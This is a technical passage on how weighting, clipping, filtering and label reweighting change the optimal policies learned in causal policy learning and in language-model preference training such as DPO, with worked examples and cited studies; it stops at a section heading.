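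For the proof, let m(x) be the average outcome under the best treatment for people of kind x, and let d(x) be the amount by which a policy falls short of it. The shortfall d(x) is never negative, because a mixture of treatments can't do better than the best one. The weighted value is then

V(π; w) = E[ w(x) m(x) ] − E[ w(x) d(x) ].

1. The first term is the same for every policy, so the best policies are those with the smallest weighted shortfall.
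2. The class contains a policy with no shortfall for anyone, so the smallest weighted shortfall is zero.
3. Because w is positive everywhere and d is never negative, a policy's weighted shortfall is zero only if d(x) = 0 for essentially everyone.
4. That last condition doesn't involve w, so the same policies satisfy it under any positive weights.

The lemma guarantees only that a perfect policy stays at the top of the ranking when the weights change. The order of imperfect policies can still change, so if the class contains no perfect policy, the best one in it can depend on the weights.

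### Choosing weights for precision

Since many weighted objectives share the same best policies, an analyst can choose the one that is easiest to estimate. Kallus looks for the weights that minimise estimation variance for whichever policy is hardest to evaluate. With two treatments and equally noisy outcomes, the answer is the overlap weights, e(x)(1 − e(x)). With m treatments, the weight is proportional to

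1 / ( Σ_a 1/e(a | x) + m/2 − 1 ),

where e(a | x) is the probability that a person of kind x received treatment a. With three treatments, the denominator is 9.5 for someone equally likely to get each, and 41.6 for someone with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%. The second person counts less than a quarter as much as the first.

Kallus tested the method on simulated people with two characteristics, x₁ and x₂, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Treatment changed a person's outcome by x₁ + x₂ + 1/4, so the best rule was to treat everyone on one side of a straight line. In the main comparison, the chance of having received treatment rose from 50% at x₁ = 0 to about 99.98% at x₁ = 1. Kallus estimated the line with several standard methods, with and without retargeting, and averaged the results over 5,000 simulated datasets at each sample size. Retargeting reduced regret, the average loss compared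 with giving each person their best treatment, by roughly a factor of ten.

The gain can be this large because both treatments are common among people near x₁ = 0, so their data are enough to locate the line that determines everyone else's treatment. This depends on the optimal boundary being straight. In a second version, Kallus transformed the characteristics so that no straight line was optimal. Retargeting still helped in moderate samples, but in the largest ones the doubly robust method, which combines inverse weights with a model of outcomes, did slightly better without it.

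The second test used a French experiment in which 43,977 unemployed people received standard services, intensive counselling from a public agency, or similar counselling from a private one. Kallus trained policies on a random fifth of these people and evaluated the policies on the rest, repeating this 1,440 times. To imitate observational data, Kallus split each training sample into three parts by characteristics such as work experience, then discarded most people from two of the three treatment groups in each part. The evaluation data remained randomised, so they gave a fair test of the policies.

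The outcome was whether a person was re-employed within six months, minus a cost for their programme. Kallus set each programme's cost equal to its average re-employment rate. A policy that gave everyone the same programme would therefore score about zero, and a positive score is the gain from matching people to programmes. The scores below are per 1,000 people.

| Estimation method | Without retargeting | With retargeting |
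|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | 2.09 | 2.65 |
| Doubly robust | 1.14 | 1.93 |
| Outcome model only | −3.42 | −3.42 |

The improvements are 27% and 70% in relative terms, but each is less than one extra job per 1,000 people. The small standard errors, about 0.006, reflect variation between random splits of one study, so they don't measure how well the gain would carry over to other job seekers.

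### Zero weights and capped weights

The lemma doesn't cover trimming, because step 3 of the proof fails when some weights are zero. A policy can then make any choice for the dropped people without affecting its weighted value. If trimming removes group C from the three-group example, "treat everyone" and "treat only A and B" tie for first, even though the second denies group C a gain of 10. The truly best policy is still among those tied for first, but even unlimited data wouldn't break the tie.

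The policy's choice for group C then depends on something other than the data about that group, such as the shape of the policy class. *Overlap-Adaptive Regularization for Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation* (Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about models that predict a separate effect for each kind of patient. Retargeting alone does not control how such a model generalises beyond the target population. Small positive weights avoid an exact tie, but in a finite sample they leave very little evidence about the people who receive them.

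Capping fails for a different reason, which is that the lemma requires a weight that depends only on the person, while capping inverse weights changes them by a factor that also depends on the treatment. In the earlier example where group C averages 15 with treatment and 5 without, a cap of 10 cuts the treated weight to a fifth of its original value. An estimator that doesn't renormalise its weights then estimates the value of treatment at 3 instead of 15, while its estimate for no treatment stays at 5. A policy trained on these estimates withholds treatment from the group that benefits most, and more data wouldn't correct it.

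Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) still clip, but they choose the threshold to balance bias against variance. In *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*, they drop the weighted correction when the inverse weight exceeds the threshold and rely on the outcome model's prediction instead. In their motivating example, an unclipped method picks the worse of two policies 36.5% of the time because that policy's estimated value is noisier. Clipping can therefore lead to a better policy in a finite sample, but unlike retargeting, it introduces some bias into the estimated values.

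### When one rule has to serve everyone

A health service may want a rule simple enough to print on a card, or one that ignores ethnicity. Such restrictions can exclude every policy that is best for each person. The policy class is then misspecified, and choosing among the remaining policies means trading some people's outcomes against others'.

Suppose 60% of patients lose 2 points from treatment and 40% gain 2. Doctors have treated 10% of the first group and half of the second. If the rule can distinguish the groups, it treats only the second under any positive weights. Now suppose that the service must treat everyone or no one. Treating everyone changes the average outcome by

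0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 2 = −0.4,

so the service should treat no one. Overlap weights are 0.09 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, which reduces the first group's share from 60% to 35%. The average effect becomes about +0.6, and the weighted objective favours treating everyone. The harmed group lost influence because doctors had rarely treated it, perhaps because they knew about the harm.

Kallus acknowledges that under misspecification the chosen policy depends on how people came to be treated, but still recommends retargeting in general. Kallus argues that the patients a policy eventually serves usually differ from those in the study, so there is little reason to insist on the policy that is exactly best for the study population. This argument is stronger when the misspecification is mild, as it may have been in the simulation. It wouldn't apply to the health service in this example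 if its future patients resembled its past ones.

A compromise is to move the weights part of the way back towards equality. For two treatments and equal noise, Kallus derives

w(x) ∝ 4e(x)(1 − e(x)) / ( c + 4e(x)(1 − e(x)) ),

where a small c gives nearly equal weights and a large c gives nearly full overlap weights. With c = 0.25, the two groups in the example get weights of about 0.59 and 0.80, and treating no one is again the better choice. In the simulations, intermediate values of c helped only slightly under misspecification, and Kallus doubts that the gain justifies the trouble of choosing c.

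### When the weight leaves out the penalty

Step 1 of the proof assumes that the objective contains only weighted outcomes. Many objectives also include a penalty, and weighting the outcomes but not the penalty changes the balance between the two. Melnychuk and colleagues describe a medical example in which the penalty discourages a model from predicting very different effects for different patients. If the penalty is strong enough, a model trained with overlap weights predicts the overlap-weighted average effect for everyone. In the three-group example, that would be 2.72, even for group C, whose true effect is 10.

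Language-model training has a similar penalty, β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ), for moving away from the reference policy. Suppose a developer multiplies the reward on one prompt by w and leaves the penalty alone. The objective for that prompt is

w Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y) − β KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

To find its maximum, define a new policy,

π_w(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( w r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives w r = β log( π_w/π_ref ) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms leaves

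β log Z(x) − β KL( π ‖ π_w ).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_w. The optimum is therefore the reference policy times exp(w r/β), rescaled to add up to one. With w = 1, this is the standard solution. Any other weight has the same effect as changing the penalty on that prompt from β to β/w.

The next table shows the probability of the better of two answers when the reward gap is 1 and β is 1.

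| Weight on the reward | Reference policy gives the better answer 50% | Reference policy gives the better answer 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 29% |
| 1 | 73% | 40% |
| 2 | 88% | 65% |

In the first case, doubling the weight raises the probability of the better answer from 73% to 88%. In the second, it also changes which answer is more likely. These are the exact optima for a model that can represent any policy, so more data or a larger model would not remove the difference.

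If the weight multiplies both the reward and the penalty for departing from the reference policy, the best policy on that prompt doesn't change. Duplicating a prompt in the dataset has this effect, because the copy brings its own penalty. Doubling only the prompt's reward does change the best policy, although the two operations can look interchangeable in code. When only the reward is weighted, the model follows the reward more closely, and the reference policy less closely, for users with heavily weighted prompts than for other users.

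The size of the change depends on the reward gap divided by β. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, cite a default β of 0.04 in a popular training library at the time. With that value, a gap of 1 makes the better answer almost certain at any of the weights in the table, and only gaps of around 0.04 would produce the table's percentages. With no penalty, a sufficiently expressive model puts all its probability on the best answers under any positive weight. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, make a similar point about rescaling the chance of a correct answer.

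GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can weight rewards in this way. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) proves that, without clipping, the optimal policy at each round is the reference policy times an exponential of the normalised reward divided by β. The multiplier on a prompt's rewards depends on how often the previous policy succeeded on that prompt.

### Whether weights affect large neural networks

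The results so far describe the exact optimum of an objective. Real training uses a finite dataset and stops short of that optimum. For large networks, the weights given to people may matter more or less than these results imply.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but the effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Seventeen networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average. Networks with the same weights but different random starting values agreed on 78%, so changing the weights made no more difference than changing the starting values.

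The usual explanation is that a large network can classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't have to do worse on one class to do better on another. This resembles Kallus's lemma, but it concerns fitting a finite dataset rather than choosing the best action in a population. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels, the weights still had little effect because the network could memorise the errors too.

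Later theory supports the finding. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally explains why the effect fades. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for squared loss, even when the weights change during training. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, each update is a combination of the training inputs, whatever the weights. If those inputs are linearly independent, only one solution reachable from the starting point fits all the data, so weighted and unweighted training both end there. Zhai and colleagues also showed that the result holds approximately for very wide networks.

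Weights can still change how training reaches that solution. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on images of four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network learned to separate the two common digits by step 40 but didn't begin to tell the rare ones apart until about step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training eventually reaches the same solution with or without weights.

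Language model training often stops well before that point. In Byrd and Lipton's experiment with BERT, an early language model, the predictions of heavily weighted models took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, but developers typically fine-tuned BERT for only three or four. A penalty on large parameters also preserved some of the effect of reweighting, though Zhai and colleagues show that the penalty must be strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. The KL penalty may play a similar role in preference training, but neither study tested it.

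Evidence from current language models is mixed. Luo, Wang and colleagues (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, 2026) fine-tuned four models of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. They selected the 2.5% of training examples expected to most affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, then either doubled the weight of those examples or deleted them. The effects were weak and sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in the same examples had much stronger and more consistent effects. The experiment changed only a small part of the data, so it can't rule out larger effects from reweighting whole groups of prompts or annotators.

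Other results show that weights can affect performance. In *Filter-then-Weight* (2026), another fine-tuning study, weights calculated from raw gradients made performance worse, while weights that accounted for how the optimiser uses gradients improved it. Sana and colleagues' annotator weights also improved their model.

Removing examples can have a larger effect than giving them small weights. Byrd and Lipton found that discarding part of one class clearly shifted predictions towards the other, and that weighting the remaining examples to correct the imbalance didn't undo the shift. A network still trains on an example with a weight of 1/256, but a discarded example places no constraint on it. In a large network trained long enough, a mask may therefore change the model where a very small weight would not.

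## Reweighting comparison pairs and labels in DPO

Kallus's lemma covers weights on whole prompts, which leave the best response to each prompt unchanged. Weights on comparison pairs can change the ranking of responses when annotators differ, even with unlimited data. Weights on labels, which count a vote for one response more than a vote for the other, affect the result even when there is only one pair and all annotators have the same preferences.

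### How DPO combines conflicting preferences

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, which is anything that influences an annotator's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most of the feedback disfavours information about the Pell Grant, a U.S. aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave it out, which slightly benefits most users but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

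They prove that if annotators compare pairs drawn uniformly at random, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited data ranks responses by Borda count. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, adapt the result to DPO and to other ways of drawing the pairs. If both responses in a pair come independently from a distribution D, the Borda count of a response y is

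B(y) = Σ D(y′) · P(y beats y′),

where the sum runs over the possible alternatives y′ and the probability is for a randomly chosen annotator.

To see why DPO produces this ranking, write s(y) = β log( π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ) for the reward that a policy implies. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives one condition for each response:

Σ D(y′) · σ( s(y) − s(y′) ) = B(y).

The left side is the policy's predicted win rate for y, and the right side is y's true win rate. The predicted rate is the same increasing function of s(y) for every response, so responses with higher Borda counts have higher s. This ranks responses by the ratio π/π_ref, so the response with the highest Borda count gains the most relative to the reference policy but doesn't necessarily become the most probable.

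When all annotators share one set of Bradley–Terry rewards, those rewards satisfy the condition for any D. When annotators differ, Borda count can disagree with the average of their rewards. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90% of annotators give y₁ a reward of 0.5 and y₂ a reward of 1. The other 10% also give y₁ 0.5, but they find y₂ offensive and give it −10. The average reward is 0.5 for y₁ and −0.1 for y₂, yet y₂ wins 56% of the comparisons. DPO ranks y₂ first because each annotator's vote counts equally, however strongly they like or dislike a response. To put y₁ first, a developer would have to give the minority's votes about 2.2 times their normal weight.

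Shirali and colleagues treat the average reward as the proper target. A person's choices determine their rewards only up to an added constant, and the combined ranking should not depend on that constant. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards meet this requirement, and equal weights are the obvious choice. The researchers also call the choice of how to combine rewards a social and policy question, since a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Under Bradley–Terry, however, the estimated strength of a preference depends on how consistently someone chooses. A slight but perfectly consistent preference therefore looks the same as an intense one, and averaging the rewards does not remove this problem.

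### Changing which responses annotators compare

Borda count depends on D, so the ranking can change when a developer samples or weights the pairs differently. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three responses and two equally common types of annotator. The Borda counts below follow from the annotators' rewards when y₁ and y₂ are equally likely to enter a comparison.

| Response | Reward, type A | Reward, type B | Average reward | Borda count, D(y₃) = 0.02 | Borda count, D(y₃) = 0.04 |
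|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5005 | 0.5020 |
| y₂ | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.5014 | 0.5018 |
| y₃ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.4533 | 0.4543 |

y₁ and y₂ almost tie when compared directly, with y₁ winning 49.8% of the time. Type A nearly always picks y₁ and type B nearly always picks y₂. Type B's stronger preference barely affects the win rate because a gap of 5 already makes the choice almost certain. But y₁ beats y₃ 57% of the time, while y₂ beats it only 52% of the time. More comparisons with y₃ therefore help y₁, which overtakes y₂ when D(y₃) reaches about 0.037, even though y₂ has a higher average reward than y₁ throughout and y₃ is nobody's first choice.

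The gaps in the table are small enough that a real dataset could show either order by chance. Uniform sampling gives a clearer difference, with 0.524 for y₁ and 0.507 for y₂. Shirali and colleagues add that the winner depends on how noisy the annotators are. If the same people choose less consistently, as though every reward gap were half as large, uniform sampling puts y₂ first again.

To find out how common such reversals might be, they analyzed 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated each group's reward for each answer from the share of the group that chose it, then calculated Borda counts under different sampling distributions. For 306 questions (20%), at least one distribution that still included every answer gave a different ranking from uniform sampling. For 136 of those, at least one such distribution changed the top answer.

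Total variation distance measures the size of the change. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which equals the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. With four answers at 25% each, moving 23 percentage points from one answer to another produces a distance of 0.23. For half of the questions whose ranking could change, a distance below 0.23 was enough to change it.

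In one survey question, 5,101 people rated how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, choosing from four answers that ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Shirali and colleagues divided the respondents by political leaning. Under uniform sampling, Borda count ranked the third answer first, although it was the second or third preference in each group. Average reward ranked "not at all likely" first. Moving the sampling distribution by 0.2 changed the Borda winner. Shirali and colleagues calculated these results from survey answers, without pairwise votes or model training, and searched specifically for distributions that changed the rankings. For four in five questions, the ranking stayed the same under every distribution.

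Besides changing D, weighting individual pairs can give each response a different set of opponents. At the optimum, each response's predicted win rate still matches its observed win rate, but a high win rate no longer guarantees a high rank, because the opponents may be weak. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also concludes that the optimal DPO policy depends on the data distribution, and that DPO and RLHF can converge to very different policies.

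If a dataset has only one pair for each prompt, weighting pairs amounts to weighting prompts, which doesn't change the winner under a flexible policy. With a limited policy, pair weights can change the winner even if annotators agree. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable parameter, so it can make response 1 more probable only by making response 2 less probable. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gives response 2 the highest probability, 48%, and raises the average reward from 1 to 1.17. With 50 comparisons between responses 1 and 3 and five of each other pair, it gives response 2 the lowest probability, 21%, and the average reward falls to 0.895. The frequent comparison correctly favours response 1 over response 3, but training on it also makes response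 2, the best response, less probable.

### Weights that depend on the label

Suppose a share p of annotators prefers y to y′. Give each vote for y the weight a and each vote for y′ the weight b. If the model predicts that y wins with probability s, the expected loss on this pair is

−a p log s − b(1 − p) log(1 − s),

and its minimum is at

s = a p / ( a p + b(1 − p) ).

With p = 0.6 and weights of 2 and 1, the fitted probability is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. Collecting more votes from the same annotators would not bring it back to 0.6.

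In log-odds, the formula becomes

log( s/(1 − s) ) = log( p/(1 − p) ) + log(a/b).

Label weights therefore add log(a/b), which is 0.69 here, to the reward gap, whatever the original split. They reverse the preference when b/a exceeds p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 for a 60–40 split. The effect on the policy can be much larger than the effect on s, because DPO divides the reward gap by β. With β = 0.1, the odds of y against y′ are about 58 times their value under the reference policy at the unweighted optimum, and about 59,000 times that value at the weighted optimum.

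A common special case is a weight that depends only on the winning response. If Bradley–Terry holds, weighting each comparison by g(winner) has exactly the same effect as adding log g(y) to the reward of every response y. A developer who doubles the weight of comparisons won by short responses therefore adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the reward of every short response, even if they only meant to balance the dataset.

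DPO's own gradient also contains a factor that depends on the label. Let z be the gap between the rewards that the policy implies for y and y′. Each vote for y pushes the gap up in proportion to 1 − σ(z), and each vote for y′ pushes it down in proportion to σ(z). For 100 votes split 60 to 40, the pushes balance when

60 · (1 − σ(z)) = 40 · σ(z),

which gives σ(z) = 0.6. The factor is what makes the fit stop at the annotators' actual split. With a constant factor in its place, the 60 votes would always outweigh the 40 and the gap would grow without limit. Weights of 2 and 1 change the balance to 120 · (1 − σ(z)) = 40 · σ(z), which gives 0.75 again.

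Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, call this factor loss reweighting, so it is easily confused with weights that a developer adds. From experiments on how the gradients develop during training, they conclude that it mostly reduces the influence of pairs the policy has already learned, which limits overfitting, but provides little useful information about reward. At the first update, the factor is the same for every pair. As *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out, a policy that starts as a copy of the reference has z = 0 for every pair, however large the difference in quality.

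Weights that a developer adds can also depend on the policy. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes one such method, weighted preference optimization (WPO), which is meant to compensate for the difference between the stored responses and what the current policy would write. It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a policy-dependent weight and treats that weight as a constant when calculating the gradient. If the weight doesn't depend on which response won, it can't shift the fitted probability on a single pair. But it does change how much each pair counts relative to the others as training proceeds, so when annotators disagree, the target ranking can change too.

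### Filtering and weighting by reward margin

Many methods select or weight comparisons by reward margin, which is the winner's score minus the loser's according to some model. Whether this acts on pairs or on labels depends on where the labels came from. If the same scores also decided the winner, no label can contradict them, so a minimum margin only selects pairs. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* describes such a filter, based on rubric scores. Raising the minimum from one point to five cut the data from 148,764 pairs to 1,815 and raised the share of pairs won by a stronger "teacher" model's response from about 30% to between 35% and 38%. The stricter filter therefore changed the mix of winners as well as selecting clearer differences.

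The filter can remove pairs with questionable labels when the scores come from a different judge than the labels. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an independent reward model to check five public DPO datasets. In four of them, the response labeled as preferred scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. They then combined the datasets into UltraMix, leaving out pairs whose labels the reward model contradicted and other data they considered redundant or poor. UltraMix is 30% smaller than the best single dataset, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks.

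In the label-weight formula, this filter sets one weight to zero. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer y but the reward model scores y′ higher. The filter deletes the votes for y and keeps the votes for y′, so the fitted probability for y′ goes from 40% to 100%. The same happens at any split if somebody voted for y′. With unlimited data, the target on every pair would be the response that the reward model scores higher. That may well be an improvement when the original labels are careless. Several of the benchmarks consist of mathematics or code problems with correct answers, and these can't detect the loss of a legitimate preference.

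Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, keeps every comparison and adjusts its weight, with the aim of learning more from close calls and less from obvious ones. A reward model first estimates the margin h between the labelled winner and loser. For most comparisons the weight is then

w(h) = σ( c · h ) / σ(h),

where c is above 1 for small margins and below 1 for large ones. Opposite votes on the same pair have margins h and −h, so they get different weights. If the reward model is accurate, p equals σ(h), and the label-weight formula gives a fitted probability of σ(c · h). The policy learns a reward gap c times the true one. With c = 4, the largest value in one of Rho's experiments, a 60–40 split becomes 84–16.

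Rho's Proposition 4.1 states that the fitted gap is c times the true gap for every pair, but it does not account for a cap in the method. To keep training stable, Rho sets the weight to 1 for any vote that contradicts the reward model by more than a threshold. Suppose the true gap is 8, the threshold is 7 and c is 0.5. Without the cap, a contrary vote would get a weight of about 54 and a majority vote a weight slightly below 1, which would reduce the fitted gap to 4. With the cap, the fitted gap is 7.98 in the limit of unlimited data, so the reweighting has almost no effect. A finite dataset would rarely show either result, because only about one vote in 3,000 goes against the preferred response when the true gap is 8.

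When a language model judged summaries of Reddit posts, the method's win rate against ordinary DPO exceeded its loss rate by 31 to 35 percentage points. A version that only amplified narrow majorities beat the untrained model by 80 to 83 points, compared with 42 to 45 for DPO, so amplification accounts for most of the gain. These results suggest that summaries improve when a model treats narrow majorities as decisive, but they don't show whether the minority had good reasons for its preference on those pairs.

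Rho also describes an earlier method, β-DPO, which samples pairs for each batch according to how close the policy's margin is to a chosen value. When that value is positive, a vote that agrees with the policy is more likely to be selected than the opposite vote on the same pair. Preferences that contradict what the policy has already learned therefore lose weight, and each update can widen the difference.

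### Token weights in PORT

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, apply weights to tokens instead of whole comparisons. They argue that a mislabelled response can still contain harmless or useful passages, so a method should reduce the influence only of the parts most affected by the error. DPO's reward gap is a sum of terms over token positions, and PORT multiplies each term by

w = γ · exp( −ρ( F_l − F_w ) ).

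F_w and F_l are the percentile ranks, within the batch, of the probabilities the policy gives to the winner's and the loser's token at that position. If the policy gives the losing token a much higher probability, PORT treats this as a sign of a wrong label and lowers the weight. With the reported settings, γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, weights range from about 1.1 to 2.0.

These weights apply inside the logistic function, so using them isn't the same as duplicating or removing records. If every token has the same weight, that weight multiplies β, which limits how far the policy moves but doesn't reverse any preference. But the weights also depend on the label. Reversing a vote exchanges F_w and F_l, so the vote that agrees with the policy gets the larger weight.

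Suppose all the tokens in a pair have weight c₁ when y wins and c₂ when y′ wins. At a reward gap of zero, moving toward y lowers the loss only if c₁p is greater than c₂(1 − p), which is the same reversal condition as with ordinary label weights. At most, c₁ is 1.8 times c₂, which is enough to overturn a 64% majority against the response that is more probable under the policy. In a more typical case, the average difference in rank was 0.37 across 64 pairs that a small model separated well before any preference training, which would overturn majorities of up to about 55%. PORT therefore has a modest effect on any one preference, but it consistently favours responses that are already probable under the policy.

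Zhu and colleagues recognise that weights can themselves introduce a bias. Let g be the gradient on clean labels, g_w the weighted gradient on clean labels and g̃_w the weighted gradient on noisy ones. The total error is

g̃_w − g = ( g̃_w − g_w ) + ( g_w − g ).

The first bracket is the distortion from wrong labels, and the second is the bias from reweighting. The second plays the same part as estimand mismatch in Barnard and colleagues' formula, because it would remain if every label were correct. Zhu and colleagues bound its size by

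C · √( 2 KL( p_w ‖ p ) ),

where p is the original distribution of the data, p_w is the reweighted one and C is a constant. They choose weights that minimise a sum of the noise and the KL divergence. In theory the best weight falls exponentially with the chance of a wrong label multiplied by the size of the token's gradient. PORT's ranks are a cheap substitute for that product, with which they have a correlation of 0.45.

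The bound limits how far the gradient moves at a given policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the final ranking stays the same. For example, if half the records have a weight of 1.5 and the other half 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.13 and the square root in the bound is about 0.51. The total variation distance is 0.25, which is slightly more than it took to change the ranking in half of the susceptible Pew questions. The derivation also assumes that the weights average 1 and stay the same when the winner and loser are swapped, but the formula PORT uses in practice satisfies neither assumption.

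The theory gives a sufficient condition for weighting to help. If annotators err at random at a fixed rate below one half, this condition fails at the start of training, when the policy can't yet tell good labels from bad, but holds later. If errors are more common on close pairs, the condition holds only when annotators are noisier than the policy's own predictions imply. When annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, reweighting offers no benefit, because DPO estimates the reward gap from the inconsistency in their labels.

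In the experiments, Zhu and colleagues added the errors themselves. After they flipped 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm, an instruction dataset, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PORT had a win rate of 67.6%, compared with 56.8% for DPO. On a dataset about harmful requests, increasing the flipped labels from 20% to 40% lowered the share of safe responses from 45% to 38% with DPO and from 56% to 53% with PORT. On a newer 4-billion-parameter model, a filtering method called SamS matched PORT's win rate.

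### Mistaken labels and minority views

The argument for weighting labels is that it can restore a target that errors have distorted. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer y, but one vote in five is recorded for the wrong response. The data then show a 68% majority for y, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Giving votes for y about 1.9 times the weight of votes for y′ brings the fitted probability back to 80%. But the recorded votes would be the same if there were no errors and 68% of annotators really preferred y, and in that case these weights would exaggerate the majority.

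If each label flips with the same probability ε < 1/2, the errors don't change DPO's ranking when data are unlimited. They change each response's Borda count from B(y) to ε + (1 − 2ε)B(y), which preserves the order. They do shrink the reward gaps, which makes ranking mistakes more likely in a finite dataset. Errors that depend on content, such as favoring the longer response, can change the order even with unlimited data.

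*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) presents RW-DPO, which estimates a reliability between 0 and 1 for each comparison. A value of 1 means the label is trustworthy, 0.5 means it carries no information, and 0 means the opposite label is correct. Comparisons whose labels match the fitted model's predictions keep a reliability of exactly 1, and only those whose labels clearly contradict the predictions lose weight.

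They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 comparisons, with some labels flipped at random, and measured each resulting model's win rate against a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels.

| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO almost removes the damage from flipped labels, although it doesn't identify them reliably. It marked 30–31% of the flipped comparisons as suspect, but also 11–13% of the others. Between about half and three quarters of its total correction fell on labels that had not been flipped. It also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped. The original data may already have contained errors, or the model may benefit from discounting labels that contradict it, whether or not they are mistakes. The win rates can't distinguish between these explanations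 because a reward model judged the responses.

The theory in the same paper explains why detection is so hard. Suppose a judge already knew the true reward gap d on a pair and had to decide from one vote whether the label was flipped, with both possibilities equally likely beforehand. The lowest achievable error rate is

1 / ( 1 + e^|d| ).

An honest vote goes against the better response 27% of the time when the gap is 1, and 40% of the time for a 60–40 pair. Identifying every flipped label in a dataset of n comparisons requires gaps of about log n. For 19,852 comparisons that is close to 10. Few pairs of competent answers have a gap that large, since only about one honest vote in 20,000 would go against the better response.

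Collecting more anonymous votes on the same pair gives a better estimate of p but doesn't explain why voters disagree. Two groups that each choose y two thirds of the time produce the same overall share of votes for y as two equally large groups that choose it 97% and 37% of the time. The average reward gap is 0.69 in the first case and 1.41 in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

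Linking votes to the people who cast them helps distinguish random errors from settled disagreement. If each annotator in the 68–32 example judged the same pair twice, with enough time in between to forget the first answer, a person's two answers would match about 56% of the time if everyone preferred y and the minority votes were random slips. They would match every time if the minority had a settled preference for y′. Shirali and colleagues use linked votes in a similar way to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people, and add a correction for this variation to DPO. In a simulation with three types of annotator, the correction moved the policy towards the one with the best average reward. Labels from every type on every pair would in principle allow exact recovery of that policy, but only with a loss that discards pairs on which the types disagree.

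Developers can't use repeated votes to detect a mistake that someone makes consistently, such as misreading the instructions, so they need other evidence. Zhu and colleagues' example of a wrong label concerns the capital of Australia, which is easy to look up. But developers can't look up how long a summary should be or whether an admissions chatbot should mention the Pell Grant. For the chatbot, a record of the annotators' family incomes would be useful. Without it, a method such as RW-DPO could discount votes for the grant information as errors because they contradict the fitted model.

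## Dropping comparisons on which annotators disagree

RW-DPO and similar methods use a fitted model to infer which labels are doubtful. A more direct check is to show the same pair to several people. When they disagree, developers usually keep only the majority's choice or delete the comparison. Both practices remove minority votes, so they change the target even if every annotator answered carefully.

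### How often annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two public datasets of mostly real user requests. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers counted preferences as diverging when annotators favoured different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

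They then read samples of these pairs to find out why people disagreed. The most common cause was length, which contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other 53. Formatting and prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation were also common causes. Factual mistakes and other errors contributed to 14% and 24% of cases, respectively. More careful annotators might agree about the errors, but they would still differ on how long an answer should be.

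Zhang and colleagues describe majority voting as the standard way to combine labels before training a reward model. A unanimity filter keeps a comparison only if all its annotators agree. Developers also use looser filters. For example, the original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues restored for their study. Developers can also screen annotators and hire only those who tend to agree with a reference group.

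### What happens to a 60–40 split

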